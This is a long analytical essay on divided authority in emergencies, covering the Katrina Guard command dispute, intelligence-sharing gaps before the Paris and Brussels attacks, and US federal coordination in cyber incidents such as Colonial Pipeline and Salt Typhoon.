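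The two congressional reports disagree about what the offer meant. *A Failure of Initiative* stresses that the offer would not have put the Guard under federal control, since Honoré would have answered to Blanco for those troops. But *Military Operations* says that if the two chains of command conflicted, the federal one would prevail. This clause would have decided every serious disagreement in Bush's favor, so Blanco had good reason to see the offer as a transfer of command. Her usual objection, that the Guard would lose its police powers, was probably weaker here because the Guard would have stayed in state service.

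Blanco rejected the dual-hat plan on Saturday morning. About two hours later, Bush announced that he was sending 7,200 active-duty troops under Honoré, while the Guard stayed under Blanco. Paul McHale, the Pentagon official who had recommended the plan, later said he was glad it had failed because it would have caught an officer in the "crossfire" between a president and a governor.

The House committee said Blanco's refusal had delayed the active-duty troops. The Senate committee could not establish why Bush had waited, because the White House would not let it interview officials. Both the White House and Blanco's office denied that the dispute had caused any delay. The formal offer was under discussion only from Friday to Saturday, so it can directly explain about one day of a five-day wait. A larger reason was that the Pentagon thought it had enough soldiers coming. The number of Guard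 troops in Louisiana rose from about 6,000 on Tuesday to more than 17,000 on Saturday. Honoré, who wanted helicopters and buses, had advised on Thursday against sending more active-duty ground troops.

### What the reviews found

House investigators listed hundreds of mistakes in February 2006. Eight days later, the White House's own review blamed inexperienced managers and a lack of planning, discipline and leadership but avoided blaming individuals, according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). The review also proposed that the federal government take over from states and localities in "extraordinary circumstances", The Washington Times (2006) reported. In April the Senate committee issued 186 findings and recommended abolishing FEMA and creating a stronger agency, according to JURIST's *Hurricane Katrina investigation report* (2006).

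Early estimates put the death toll at more than 1,800. The National Hurricane Center lowered the figure to 1,392 in its revised *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023), after researchers reviewed victims' medical records. The storm directly caused 520 of those deaths, 341 of them in Louisiana, according to WGNO's *Hurricane Katrina death toll lower, damage estimate higher, new federal report says*. These figures do not show how many people a faster response would have saved.

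A single undisputed commander from the first day might have started the Superdome evacuation sooner and sent help to the Convention Center. But the New Orleans fire department would still have had no boats and the police only five, and the Guard would still have lost boats and trucks that it had parked in one of the lowest parts of the city. FEMA had been short of more than 15 percent of its staff for over a year. Some failures came from poor leadership on tasks that clearly belonged to one agency, such as Brown's failure to deliver the buses he had promised. City officials also left as many as 200 of their own buses unused on safe ground because they did not communicate with one another.

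Mississippi faced the same storm as Louisiana under the same laws, and its governor, Haley Barbour, also kept command of his National Guard. After a short period of chaos, the state and FEMA set up a joint command that worked. Mississippi's senior officials had already trained in the standard system for running emergencies, while Louisiana had to bring in consultants to teach it to its staff after the storm. Mississippi did not have a large flooded city to empty, and it too ran short of food, water and ice for about ten days. Still, its experience suggests that divided authority is manageable when officials have prepared for it.

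### The 2006 reforms and Hurricane Sandy

Congress kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but strengthened it through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. The agency's head must now have experience in emergency management and can advise the president directly, so a future director would not need to bypass the secretary. FEMA can send urgent help before a state asks. The Act also bars a Principal Federal Official from giving orders to FEMA's coordinating officer, which addresses the confusion over Allen's role.

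Congress also amended the Insurrection Act that month so that a president could use troops to restore order after a natural disaster if the state could not. Nobody had consulted the governors. At a 2007 hearing described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *"Bad Process," "Bad Policy"*, Senator Patrick Leahy called the amendment bad process and bad policy. Congress repealed it in early 2008.

Governors and the Pentagon then returned to the dual-hat idea. In 2011 Congress made a "dual-status commander" the usual arrangement when Guard and active-duty troops respond to a disaster together. The president and the governor must both agree to the appointment, and the commander is normally a Guard officer, who takes orders from each of them through a separate chain. Neither chain automatically prevails. This removes the clause that had made the 2005 offer so hard for Blanco to accept, but it leaves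 any real disagreement between the president and the governor unresolved.

Hurricane Sandy, which struck the Northeast in October 2012, was the first big test. President Obama signed emergency declarations before landfall, FEMA moved people and supplies into place early, and New York and New Jersey accepted dual-status commanders without the kind of dispute seen in Louisiana. But each commander had authority in only one of the several states the storm hit, and some active-duty troops began work in New York outside the dual-status commander's control. The reform had eased the conflict between Washington and each governor but did not solve the problem of coordinating across state lines. Sandy was also an easier test, because city and state governments could still function and ask for what they needed.

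### FEMA and the states in 2026

The division of responsibility is now less certain than it was after Sandy. The law still lets a governor request aid and a president grant it, but the Trump administration wants states to do more themselves. A Trump-appointed panel has proposed an overhaul of FEMA. It would make aid harder for survivors to get and leave more of the burden to state and local agencies, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*. KGTV's *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reported on a July Associated Press analysis, which found that Trump was taking longer to approve aid and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states.

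Some members of Congress want to move the other way. The bipartisan FEMA Act would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security. Its supporters told a House committee in July that it would make aid easier for survivors and local governments to obtain, according to *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (Newhouse, 2026). Brown (2026) found in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that by September the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, but states still did not know what help to expect.

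On October 20 FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials to build up enough money and capacity to handle most disasters without federal help. *FEMA Chief Tells States* (Williams, 2026) reports that many states say they can't. There is a reasonable case for asking states to pay for routine storms, since a state that expects Washington to pay has less reason to prepare. But a state can plan for a firm rule much more easily than for a case-by-case decision. If a storm does $400 million of damage to public property and Washington pays its usual 75 percent when the president approves aid, the state and its towns will owe $100 million with approval and $400 million without it. If they put the chance of approval at 70 percent, their expected bill is $190 million. A reserve of that size would be nearly twice what they need if aid is approved and less than half if it is denied.

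## Belgium, France and the attacks of 2015 and 2016

The European Union's treaties leave national security to each member state, so nobody at the European level has even the limited power over national security services that a US president has over a governor. The French police learn of a Belgian suspicion only if a Belgian official tells them.

On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers sent by the Islamic State group killed 130 people in Paris and neighboring Saint-Denis. On March 22, 2016, members of the same cell killed 32 people at Brussels airport and in a metro station. Many of the attackers were known to the authorities. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2016), the report of a French parliamentary inquiry, found that every French citizen who attacked France in 2015 had come to the attention of French courts, prisons or intelligence services.

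### Six police zones in one city

Belgium has Dutch-, French- and German-speaking communities and divides power among federal, regional and local governments. A reform in 2001 created one federal police force and almost 200 local ones, including six in Brussels, a city of about 1.2 million people. A federal prosecutor handles terrorism, and local prosecutors handle most other crime. Belgium also has a civilian intelligence service, a military one, and a threat assessment unit called OCAD. A man who sold drugs, skipped parole meetings and tried to reach Syria could appear in four sets of files without seeming important in any of them.

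Members of Belgium's parliamentary inquiry wrote that the "absence of an information-sharing culture constitutes the main gap" in the security services, according to The Times of Israel's *Brussels attacks probe highlights intel sharing failures*. Belgian experts quoted there said that the six Brussels police zones shared little with one another, and that the federal police and the civilian intelligence service shared little with local forces.

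The internal borders also mattered on the day of the Brussels attacks. The airport is in Flemish Brabant, a Dutch-speaking province, and the metro station is in officially bilingual Brussels. The two areas' emergency services were unprepared to work together, according to the Belgian House of Representatives' *Investigation committee Terrorist Attacks 22 March 2016* (2018). The airport bombs exploded at 7:58 a.m. OCAD raised the threat level at 8:45, the government took over crisis management at 9:03, and the metro bomb exploded about seven minutes later. A national crisis unit that started work half an hour earlier might have had time to order the metro closed.

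### The Abdeslam brothers and a road check

Brahim and Salah Abdeslam came from Molenbeek, a Brussels municipality. In early 2015 Turkey stopped Brahim, who was apparently on his way to Syria, and sent him back to Belgium. Belgian police questioned both brothers that February and let them go. On February 9 Belgium entered an alert on Salah in the Schengen Information System (SIS), a database that police in 29 countries can search for wanted or watched people and objects. On November 13 Brahim blew himself up at a Paris café, and Salah, who had driven other bombers to the Stade de France, fled.

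At 9:10 the next morning, French gendarmes stopped a car taking Salah and two other men toward Belgium. They searched his name and found the alert, which carried instructions to collect information discreetly and call France's SIRENE bureau, the office that handles questions about such alerts. The bureau asked for details of the car, the passengers and their journey, which a gendarme phoned in at 9:40. Four minutes later the bureau sent a form to its Belgian counterpart and asked why Salah was in the system. The gendarmes had already let him go when the Belgians replied, at about 10:45, that he was a radicalized man who had wanted to join the jihad in Syria.

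Georges Fenech, the French inquiry's chairman, complained that Belgian intelligence had not added what it knew to the database, while Sébastien Pietrasanta, who wrote the main report, put more blame on the system. Belgium had entered the alert under the clause that criminal investigators normally use, rather than the one that intelligence services normally use. But a French police official told the inquiry that either clause could cover terrorism, so the gendarmes would not have learned much from the choice. Both clauses also call only for a check, not an arrest.

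If the alert had included the words "wanted to fight in Syria", the gendarmes would probably have looked for a reason to keep him longer, since it was the morning after the worst terrorist attack in French history and a state of emergency was in force. Like the searchable pointers in American intelligence databases, the alert showed that information existed without giving its content. An analyst may be able to wait a day for that content, but an answer that took an hour was useless to gendarmes at the roadside.

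Nothing in this sequence suggests rivalry, since the French and Belgian offices both answered the questions they were asked. Salah hid for four months until Belgian police arrested him in Brussels on March 18, 2016. The rest of the cell attacked four days later.

### Ibrahim El Bakraoui's expulsion from Turkey

Turkish authorities picked up Ibrahim El Bakraoui, one of the airport bombers, near the Syrian border in late June 2015. About three weeks later they expelled him to the Netherlands, where he disappeared, according to BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster. Foreign Minister Didier Reynders told Belgian MPs that Turkey had informed Belgium of the deportation on July 14, according to Euronews' *Turkey slams Belgian and Dutch officials over release of Brussels suicice bomber* (2016).

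The notice may have come too late for anyone to meet El Bakraoui's plane, but the authorities still had eight months to look for him. He was on parole after a conviction for shooting at police during a robbery, so the Belgian authorities had reason to look for him even without proof of a link to terrorism.

Interior Minister Jan Jambon publicly blamed Sébastien Joris, the Belgian police liaison officer in Turkey, for not pursuing the information about El Bakraoui firmly enough. BRF called Joris the ultimate scapegoat. Even if Joris was slow, a government that relies on one liaison officer to pass a warning between two countries has no protection when that officer falls short. Parole officials, the federal police and the Dutch could each have helped find El Bakraoui, but none of them had all the information.

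The Belgian inquiry concluded that the country had missed an "opportunity to dismantle the terrorist network in question on time" because of failings in the security services, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian terror attacks*. Its members did not claim that the attacks could have been avoided. These positions are consistent, because finding El Bakraoui in the summer of 2015 would have given investigators a lead to the other members of the network but would not have guaranteed that they reached them.

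### Abaaoud's escape and a photograph

Abdelhamid Abaaoud, a Belgian-Moroccan who helped organize the Paris attacks, had escaped capture in January 2015 because the Belgian and Greek services failed to coordinate their operations. Both services knew that a man in Athens was in telephone contact with a jihadist cell in Verviers, in eastern Belgium, and they planned to act together. The Belgians raided Verviers before the Greeks were ready, so Greek police had to improvise a mass roundup in the center of Athens, where they had traced the phone.

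Greek officials were still frustrated when the French members visited them a year later. Belgium may have had good reason to hurry, since the Verviers cell was planning an attack, but a phone call to Athens before the raid would have taken very little time.

France did not make Abaaoud a priority until that summer. Patrick Calvar, the head of the domestic intelligence service (DGSI), explained that Abaaoud was neither French nor a resident of France, and that the service already had enough French citizens in Syria to worry about. Sorting suspects by nationality is a sensible way to share work among countries, but it fails when someone like Abaaoud, a Belgian in Syria, plans an attack on Paris.

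The clearest evidence of withheld information is a photograph of four members of the attack team together. Two of them, future Stade de France bombers, registered as refugees on the Greek island of Leros on October 3, 2015, using false Syrian passports. The other two arrived at the same time. Greek authorities noticed that the second pair's papers were false and jailed them until October 28, but did not know they were terrorists. After Austrian police arrested that pair in December, another country's intelligence service sent Greece the photograph.

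Pietrasanta thought the photograph would have exposed the whole team on Leros. That seems optimistic, because officers would have had to match it to faces in a year with 1.8 million detected irregular crossings into the Schengen area. Matching it to two men held in a Greek jail would have been much easier. Greece could then have warned its partners about the other two before the attack. Nobody has shown that the unnamed service already had the photograph, or understood it, in October.

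### How France lost sight of Saïd Kouachi

France had problems similar to Belgium's, even though it has a strong central government and one official language rather than separate language communities. On January 7, 2015, Saïd and Chérif Kouachi murdered staff of the satirical newspaper Charlie Hebdo in Paris. The intelligence branch of the Paris police had tapped Saïd's phone in 2011 and again in 2014, and heard nothing conclusive. In June 2014 he moved to Reims, outside that branch's territory. The branch handed his file to the DGSI at a meeting in early July, and the DGSI agreed to take over. The DGSI then ended the surveillance because it had found no sign of terrorist activity.

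The handover worked, at least on paper, but the services were poor at interpreting what it meant to hear nothing incriminating on the wiretap. Suppose that an innocent suspect says nothing incriminating 95 percent of the time and a trained terrorist 80 percent of the time. If there was a 10 percent chance that the man was a terrorist, months of silence should lower it only to about 8.6 percent. The Assemblée nationale noted that a fruitless wiretap can itself be a sign that a suspect has learned to hide.

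The French justice system and intelligence services failed to coordinate their monitoring of some other suspects. Amedy Coulibaly, who killed four hostages at a kosher supermarket two days after the Charlie Hebdo attack, had served a sentence for plotting a terrorist's escape from prison. Nobody told the intelligence services when he got out. Samy Amimour, one of the Bataclan gunmen, was under court supervision and barred from leaving the country when he went to Syria in 2013. The intelligence services had stopped watching him once he became a defendant, to protect his right to a fair trial, and the courts did not use comparable methods to watch him. The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators in the United States had a similar legal purpose and similar drawbacks.

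Fenech counted nine French services that collected information and kept their own files, and three bodies that were supposed to coordinate them. He reported that officials in Israel, Greece, Turkey and the United States could not say who their French counterpart for counterterrorism was.

### Who was in charge at the Bataclan

There was real rivalry in the argument over the Bataclan, the concert hall where three gunmen attacked a crowd of about 1,500. Three elite intervention units could have led the response: the BRI of the Paris police, RAID of the national police, and the GIGN of the gendarmerie, which has military status. Under the rules, the unit responsible for the area normally led and the others supported it, so the BRI took charge. The government could instead have activated a joint police force under RAID's chief, as it had done at the kosher supermarket in January.

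RAID's chief, Jean-Michel Fauvergue, told the inquiry that something was wrong when a specialized national unit put itself at the disposal of a local one. Fenech agreed that the decision was hard to understand. Pietrasanta thought that a different commander would have made little or no difference, and the timing supports his view. The attack began at about 9:40 p.m. An ordinary police commander and his driver entered with handguns and shot one gunman at 9:57, which ended the mass killing. The first BRI team arrived at 10:20 and the first RAID team at 10:48. The two units divided the building between them, and no hostage died in the final assault at 12:18 a.m.

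The GIGN waited in a barracks near the Place de la Bastille. Keeping one elite unit in reserve was sensible because nobody knew that night whether there would be another attack.

The division between police and soldiers is less well known but may have mattered more. Police outside the hall came under Kalashnikov fire and had only shotguns and handguns. Soldiers on an anti-terrorist patrol stood nearby with assault rifles. When a policeman asked to use the soldiers, police headquarters refused, saying "we're not in a war zone". Fenech wrote that the soldiers could not lend their rifles either. But one soldier told the inquiry that they had held fire because they could not see the gunman. If so, permission alone would not have helped.

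The interior minister had asked in June 2015 for a plan that would let ordinary police confront a mass shooting before the elite units arrived. He got it on October 16, four weeks before the attack. The policy he announced in April 2016 gave patrol units heavier weapons and let the nearest elite unit intervene regardless of territory. Pietrasanta worried that this could lead units to race each other to the scene.

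### Why European states hold back

Jean-Jacques Colombi, who ran the French judicial police's international division, told the inquiry that investigators in almost every European country had a deep-rooted culture of possessing information. Governments also have good reason to be cautious, because the risk of a leak grows with each country that receives a secret. Services therefore prefer to share with a few trusted partners, and normally forbid them to pass the material on without permission.

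On November 16, 2015, France and Belgium set up a joint team to investigate the Paris attacks, which let their detectives share evidence without a formal request each time. The team worked well, but trust quickly suffered when repeated leaks in the French press angered the Belgians and, according to the Paris prosecutor, put parts of the investigation at risk.

Incompatible or closed databases hindered cooperation even when agencies wanted to work together. In mid-2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, still could not search the Schengen Information System (SIS) automatically. Its staff checked names by hand and made only 741 searches in 2015. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had no access at all. The SIS held 90,000 sets of fingerprints, but officers could use them only to confirm an identity they already suspected, so the prints were of little use against someone with a convincing false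 passport.

### What changed after the attacks

Europol opened a European Counter Terrorism Centre in January 2016. It brings together analysts and liaison officers to support national investigations, but it does not command police. By March 2016, France and Belgium had given Europol 2.7 terabytes of data from the Paris investigation. Colombi said no European state had handed over that part of such a case before.

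Member states also began to use Europol's databases. In 2014 they had registered 18 foreign terrorist fighters in its main information system, although thousands of Europeans went to Syria and Iraq during the war. By the end of January 2016 they had registered 1,473. The number of countries connected to the counterterrorism area of Europol's secure message network rose from 15 in early December 2015 to 25 by the summer of 2016.

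These figures show a real change in behavior and how little sharing there had been before, but they are weaker evidence of the quality of the information shared. In 2015 five countries supplied more than 90 percent of the entries on confirmed foreign fighters in another Europol database, so an empty search result might only mean that the suspect came from one of the other countries.

Schengen alerts have improved since the Abdeslam road check. Rules that took full effect in March 2023 generally require countries to enter alerts on people sought in connection with terrorist offenses, and let the alert state that link. They also created a type of check in which officers can interview the person using questions from the issuing country. A gendarme could now learn at the roadside what took the SIRENE bureaus an hour and a half in 2015, if the issuing country has recorded the link to terrorism.

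Intelligence services kept their own channel, the Counter Terrorism Group, which links the domestic services of the EU countries, Norway and Switzerland and sits outside the EU's institutions. Calvar told the French inquiry that the group's members already exchanged suspects' names in real time. In 2016 the group opened a joint platform in the Netherlands with a shared database. The services publish so little about the platform's use that outsiders cannot tell whether it would have sped up the sharing of the photograph of the four men.

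### How much overload explains

Patrick Dewael, who chaired the Belgian inquiry, said that the services had worked "day and night, to the limit of human capacity", but too often only within their own remits (The Brussels Times, *More cooperation key in investigation of terrorist attacks in Brussels*). Overload is a serious explanation, since Calvar's service was following about 2,000 of the most dangerous people in France. If watching one person around the clock takes 20 officers, watching all of them would take 40,000, many times the size of the service. Alain Tourret, a French deputy, read the French inquiry as showing that the November attacks could not have been prevented (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 4130*).

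But not every apparent shortage was real. French law capped simultaneous security wiretaps at 2,700, and the head of their oversight body told the inquiry that the services had never come close to the limit. The cap therefore did not force the services to stop wiretapping Saïd Kouachi, although a lack of staff might have. Other missed steps would have taken minutes, such as adding a line to Salah Abdeslam's alert or calling Athens before the Verviers raid.

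Fragmentation also creates some of the overload. If three offices each spend ten hours on the same suspect because they cannot see each other's files, they may learn less in those thirty hours than one office would have learned in fifteen. Hiring more staff for all three would help, but sharing the files would cost less. Rivalry is the weakest explanation. The clearest signs of it are among the elite units at the Bataclan, where it probably did the least harm.

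Sharing more information does not help when the office that receives it fails to act. On October 16, 2023, a Tunisian gunman killed two Swedish football supporters in Brussels. Tunisia had asked Belgium to extradite him the year before, and the request had reached the Brussels prosecutor's office, which had the power to act on it but did not. The justice minister resigned. Belgium's police and intelligence watchdogs, the Comités permanents P et R, investigated what OCAD had known in their *Rapport d'enquête relative à la position d'information de l'Organe de Coordination*.

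## Who responds to a major cyber incident

An American company attacked by hackers usually owns the network, holds the evidence and decides which agency to call. Most companies can choose whether to report cyber incidents to CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, though pipeline operators are among the exceptions. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA was still encouraging voluntary reports in November. Officials can therefore lack information about an attack even when their agencies share everything they have. Since 2016 the government has had a sensible division of labor for major incidents, but it gives no agency the power to choose between the others' aims when they conflict.

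### The 2016 directive

In July 2016 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41. According to MeriTalk, his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question that companies and citizens asked too often: "who do I call for help?"

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) divides the response into three simultaneous jobs. The FBI leads the "threat response", which means collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and looking for ways to disrupt the attack. The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", which means helping the victim protect its systems and finding others at risk. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, now does this work. The third job, supporting both responses with intelligence, belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In 2025, Gabbard folded the center it was supposed to use for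 this, along with two others, into other parts of the office.

Whichever agency first learns of an incident must quickly notify the others. The agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for an incident likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety. The group has no commander, and each agency keeps its legal powers and control of its own staff and equipment. The lead agencies, much like FEMA, can therefore coordinate other departments but can't give them orders.

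Each sector of critical infrastructure also has a federal department that is supposed to understand it, such as the Energy Department for fuel and electricity, and many sectors have separate regulators. The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, coordinates policy. The military's Cyber Command, whose head also runs the NSA, operates against foreign hackers on networks abroad.

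### What each agency wants from the victim

The FBI wants the victim to preserve its infected machines as evidence, while the victim wants to wipe them and get back to work. CISA wants technical details quickly so it can warn others. The NSA and Cyber Command may prefer that no warning go out, because an intruder who reads one will switch tools and disappear from view. Regulators want to know whether the victim broke their rules, which gives its lawyers a reason to tell every agency as little as possible.

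Directive 41 tells responders to balance these needs but does not rank them. It also tells them to generally let the victim decide how to notify other companies and the public. This encourages companies to report incidents, but it can let an embarrassed victim delay a warning.

In July 2021, criminals used software from the company Kaseya to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. The Washington Post reported that the FBI obtained a key that could unlock them but kept it for almost three weeks, because it was planning an operation against the gang and did not want to alert its members. The gang went offline before the operation began. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, told Congress that several agencies had made such decisions together, so this looks more like a conflict of aims than rivalry.

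Waiting can still be the right choice. Suppose that three weeks of delay cost the victims $60 million, and that the operation could prevent $300 million of later damage. With a 25 percent chance of success, the operation would be worth $75 million, so the FBI should wait. At 15 percent it would be worth $45 million, and the FBI should release the key. The decision depends on a guess about the operation's chances, usually made by the agency that wants to run it.

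### Colonial Pipeline

Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked the company's office systems. Colonial did not know whether the attackers could also reach the pipeline's controls, and by 6:10 it had shut down the entire 5,500-mile system, which carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel.

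Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning. Atlanta referred the company to the San Francisco office, which specialized in DarkSide. The FBI then arranged a call for later that day and said it would invite CISA, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021). These actions met the FBI's obligations under Directive 41.

Four days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, CISA still lacked the technical details it wanted so that it could warn other companies. Brandon Wales, its acting director, told senators that he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not, CyberScoop reported. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, disputed this the next month and said, "we would have called him", though nobody can test that claim. Wales called the wait for details "not surprising", according to Utility Dive, because responders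 had only been working on the incident since the weekend. CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on DarkSide on the day he testified, so the missing details probably did little harm to other companies.

Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins on May 8, and the Justice Department later seized about 63 of them. Blount thought that working with the FBI from the start may have helped.

The White House made the Energy Department the lead agency, a role that Directive 41 does not give it. This improvisation was reasonable because drivers were panic-buying gasoline and the fuel shortage had become as urgent as the hacking. Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, listed six federal bodies that Colonial had dealt with besides the FBI, CISA and the White House. He said that a single point of contact had been helpful and recommended one for future attacks. That would spare a victim from contacting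 nine bodies separately, but somebody would still have to choose between the FBI's wishes and CISA's.

The more serious gap was in regulation. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that Colonial did not intend to be in use and that lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity beyond a password. Even perfect cooperation between the FBI and CISA on May 7 would not have closed that account. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was responsible for pipeline security and had relied on voluntary guidelines. Its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines took effect on May 28, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. They included a duty to report incidents to CISA.

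### Change Healthcare

In February 2024 another criminal group, ALPHV, locked the systems of Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled about 15 billion medical transactions a year. The attack delayed payments to pharmacies and other providers across the country. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the intruders entered through a remote-access portal without multifactor authentication, the same weakness as at Colonial almost three years earlier.

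The Department of Health and Human Services was responsible for the health care sector, but one office prepared for emergencies, another enforced privacy rules and a third ran Medicare payments. None of them seems to have treated Change Healthcare as a company whose failure could interrupt payments nationwide. The Justice Department had examined the company closely in 2022, when it sued to stop UnitedHealth from buying it, but that case was about competition.

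A successful FBI operation may have made hospitals less safe. In December 2023 the FBI seized the websites of the ransomware gang ALPHV and helped hundreds of victims unlock their files. The gang's leader responded by encouraging attacks on hospitals. In February 2024 the FBI, CISA and the health department reported that health care had since become the gang's most frequent target. Doing nothing would also have left victims, so the FBI was not wrong to act. But the health department was responsible for protecting hospitals, and it needed time to prepare them for retaliation.

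### Salt Typhoon and the review that stopped

In 2024 investigators found that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into American telephone companies. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine victims of the group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon. The hackers took records of who had called whom and accessed information about court-ordered wiretaps.

CISA had already seen some of this activity on federal networks but thought it was a separate campaign. Jen Easterly, then its director, said in January 2025 that this work had helped investigators get copies of servers the hackers had rented. Neither clue was much use until someone connected the two, as in the earlier example of three agencies watching one man.

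The agencies formed a coordination group under Directive 41, but none of the group's three lead agencies could order a telephone company to fix its network. CISA is the federal government's main partner for the communications sector but has no regulatory power over it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does, and in January 2025 it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks. In November 2025, under a new chairman, it reversed that ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective and citing the carriers' voluntary improvements. Outsiders can hardly judge those improvements, because the carriers hold most of the evidence.

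The intrusions also exposed a disagreement about encryption. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials to use only messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the phone company from reading a message. The FBI has complained for years that this kind of encryption defeats its court-approved surveillance. The conflict comes from the agencies' different jobs, so friendlier relations would not remove it.

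The Cyber Safety Review Board was supposed to find out how the Salt Typhoon hackers had got in. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. It was modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and its members were government officials and industry experts. It never carried out its first assignment, a review of the SolarWinds espionage campaign, but in 2024 it reported that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable. It had begun work on Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on January 20, 2025, saying that it wanted to prevent the misuse of resources.

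The board could not compel anyone to testify, its members had other jobs, and some worked for competitors of the companies it might review. These weaknesses were good reasons to strengthen or replace it, but dismissing its members in the middle of a review meant that it would not establish whether the FBI, CISA and the FCC could have found the intruders sooner.

### Forty-eight rules for reporting an incident

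A company may have to report the same attack to the government several times. In 2023 a Department of Homeland Security council counted 45 active federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies, with 7 more expected, according to IT Brew (2023). GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 regulations from 27 agencies that require private companies to report incidents. The two counts used different methods, so they are weak evidence that the number has grown.

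No company is subject to all 48 regulations. Banks and other financial firms face the most, since 15 apply to their sector, though not every firm is subject to all 15. The regulations also differ on what counts as an incident, when the reporting deadline starts to run and what a report must contain. If a bank had to file six reports, and each took three hours from the few people who understand the intrusion, those people would spend 18 of the first 72 hours writing to the government.

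Of the 117 regulations that GAO examined, 80 had a reporting requirement of some kind. GAO called the requirements "potentially" duplicative but did not establish how many regulations required the same company to report the same facts. Cybersecurity Dive overstated this finding when it reported that roughly 70 percent of federal cybersecurity regulations contained redundant reporting requirements. Some overlap is also justified, because a bank regulator worried about a run on deposits and an agency hunting for malicious software need different information.

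Congress tried to simplify matters in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which told CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The bill set off an open turf fight. Monaco, by then the deputy attorney general, complained that the bill left the FBI "on the sidelines" and made the country less safe, because reports would go to CISA. She was defending her department, but she had a point, since the FBI has field offices across the country and can often send agents to a victim the same day. Congress passed the bill and required CISA to forward each report to other agencies within 24 hours.

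More than four years later, the rule is still not in force. CISA proposed it in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline and sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still awaiting approval in November. The rule will add a forty-ninth requirement to GAO's list unless regulators agree to accept one another's reports. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

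The broader effort to align the rules has stalled. The council's 2023 report recommended common definitions and deadlines, but by May 2026 the department had reported no progress. A forum of regulators has been inactive since late 2024. The National Cyber Director's office is legally responsible for coordinating the work, and it did not answer the questions GAO first sent in September 2025. Rivalry may explain part of the stall, since each regulator would have to give up a form designed for its own purposes. Changes of administration, a government shutdown and lack of attention from the White House explain at least as much.

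### CISA's losses and the 2015 law

CISA is about to receive many more reports and has far fewer people to read them. By June 2026 the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by about a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The same month, an executive order made it partly responsible for testing AI models. The Brennan Center is a critic of the administration, but Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat information, also told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars".

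The cuts affect coordination because a company will hesitate to call an agency that may have nobody to send. The FBI, which already receives many of the first calls, would then have even more influence over whether a response prioritizes gathering evidence or acting quickly.

The legal protection for sharing threat information has also become less certain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of an attack with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions. The current extension lasts until December 11, 2026, while industry groups want protection through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

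A long-term renewal of the law has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on government efforts to restrict speech on social media, partly because he objects to CISA's past contacts with those companies. The law and the agency share an acronym, and Senator Gary Peters has accused Paul of conflating them.

The lapse has done less damage than its opponents feared. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing among companies, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones from starting. This partly fits the sharing inequality described earlier, since a company with established partners already knows what it gains from them, while a newcomer sees mainly the legal risk.

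### Britain's single center

Britain put much of this work into one organization, the National Cyber Security Centre, which opened in 2016. It analyzes threats, advises companies and helps victims. Because it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, its officials can settle many conflicts between keeping information secret and warning people without negotiating with another department. However, outsiders cannot easily tell how often they choose secrecy.

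The center has no police or regulatory powers. The National Crime Agency investigates serious attacks, the information commissioner enforces data protection law, and each important sector has its own regulator. To keep victims talking, the center promises not to pass what they say to the information commissioner without their consent. American companies also keep quiet for fear that what they say will reach regulators.

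The response to the WannaCry attack on the National Health Service in May 2017 was confused even though Britain had a single center for cyber incidents. The National Audit Office found that the health service had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack and that it was not immediately clear who should lead. Some local health organizations reported the attack to the police.

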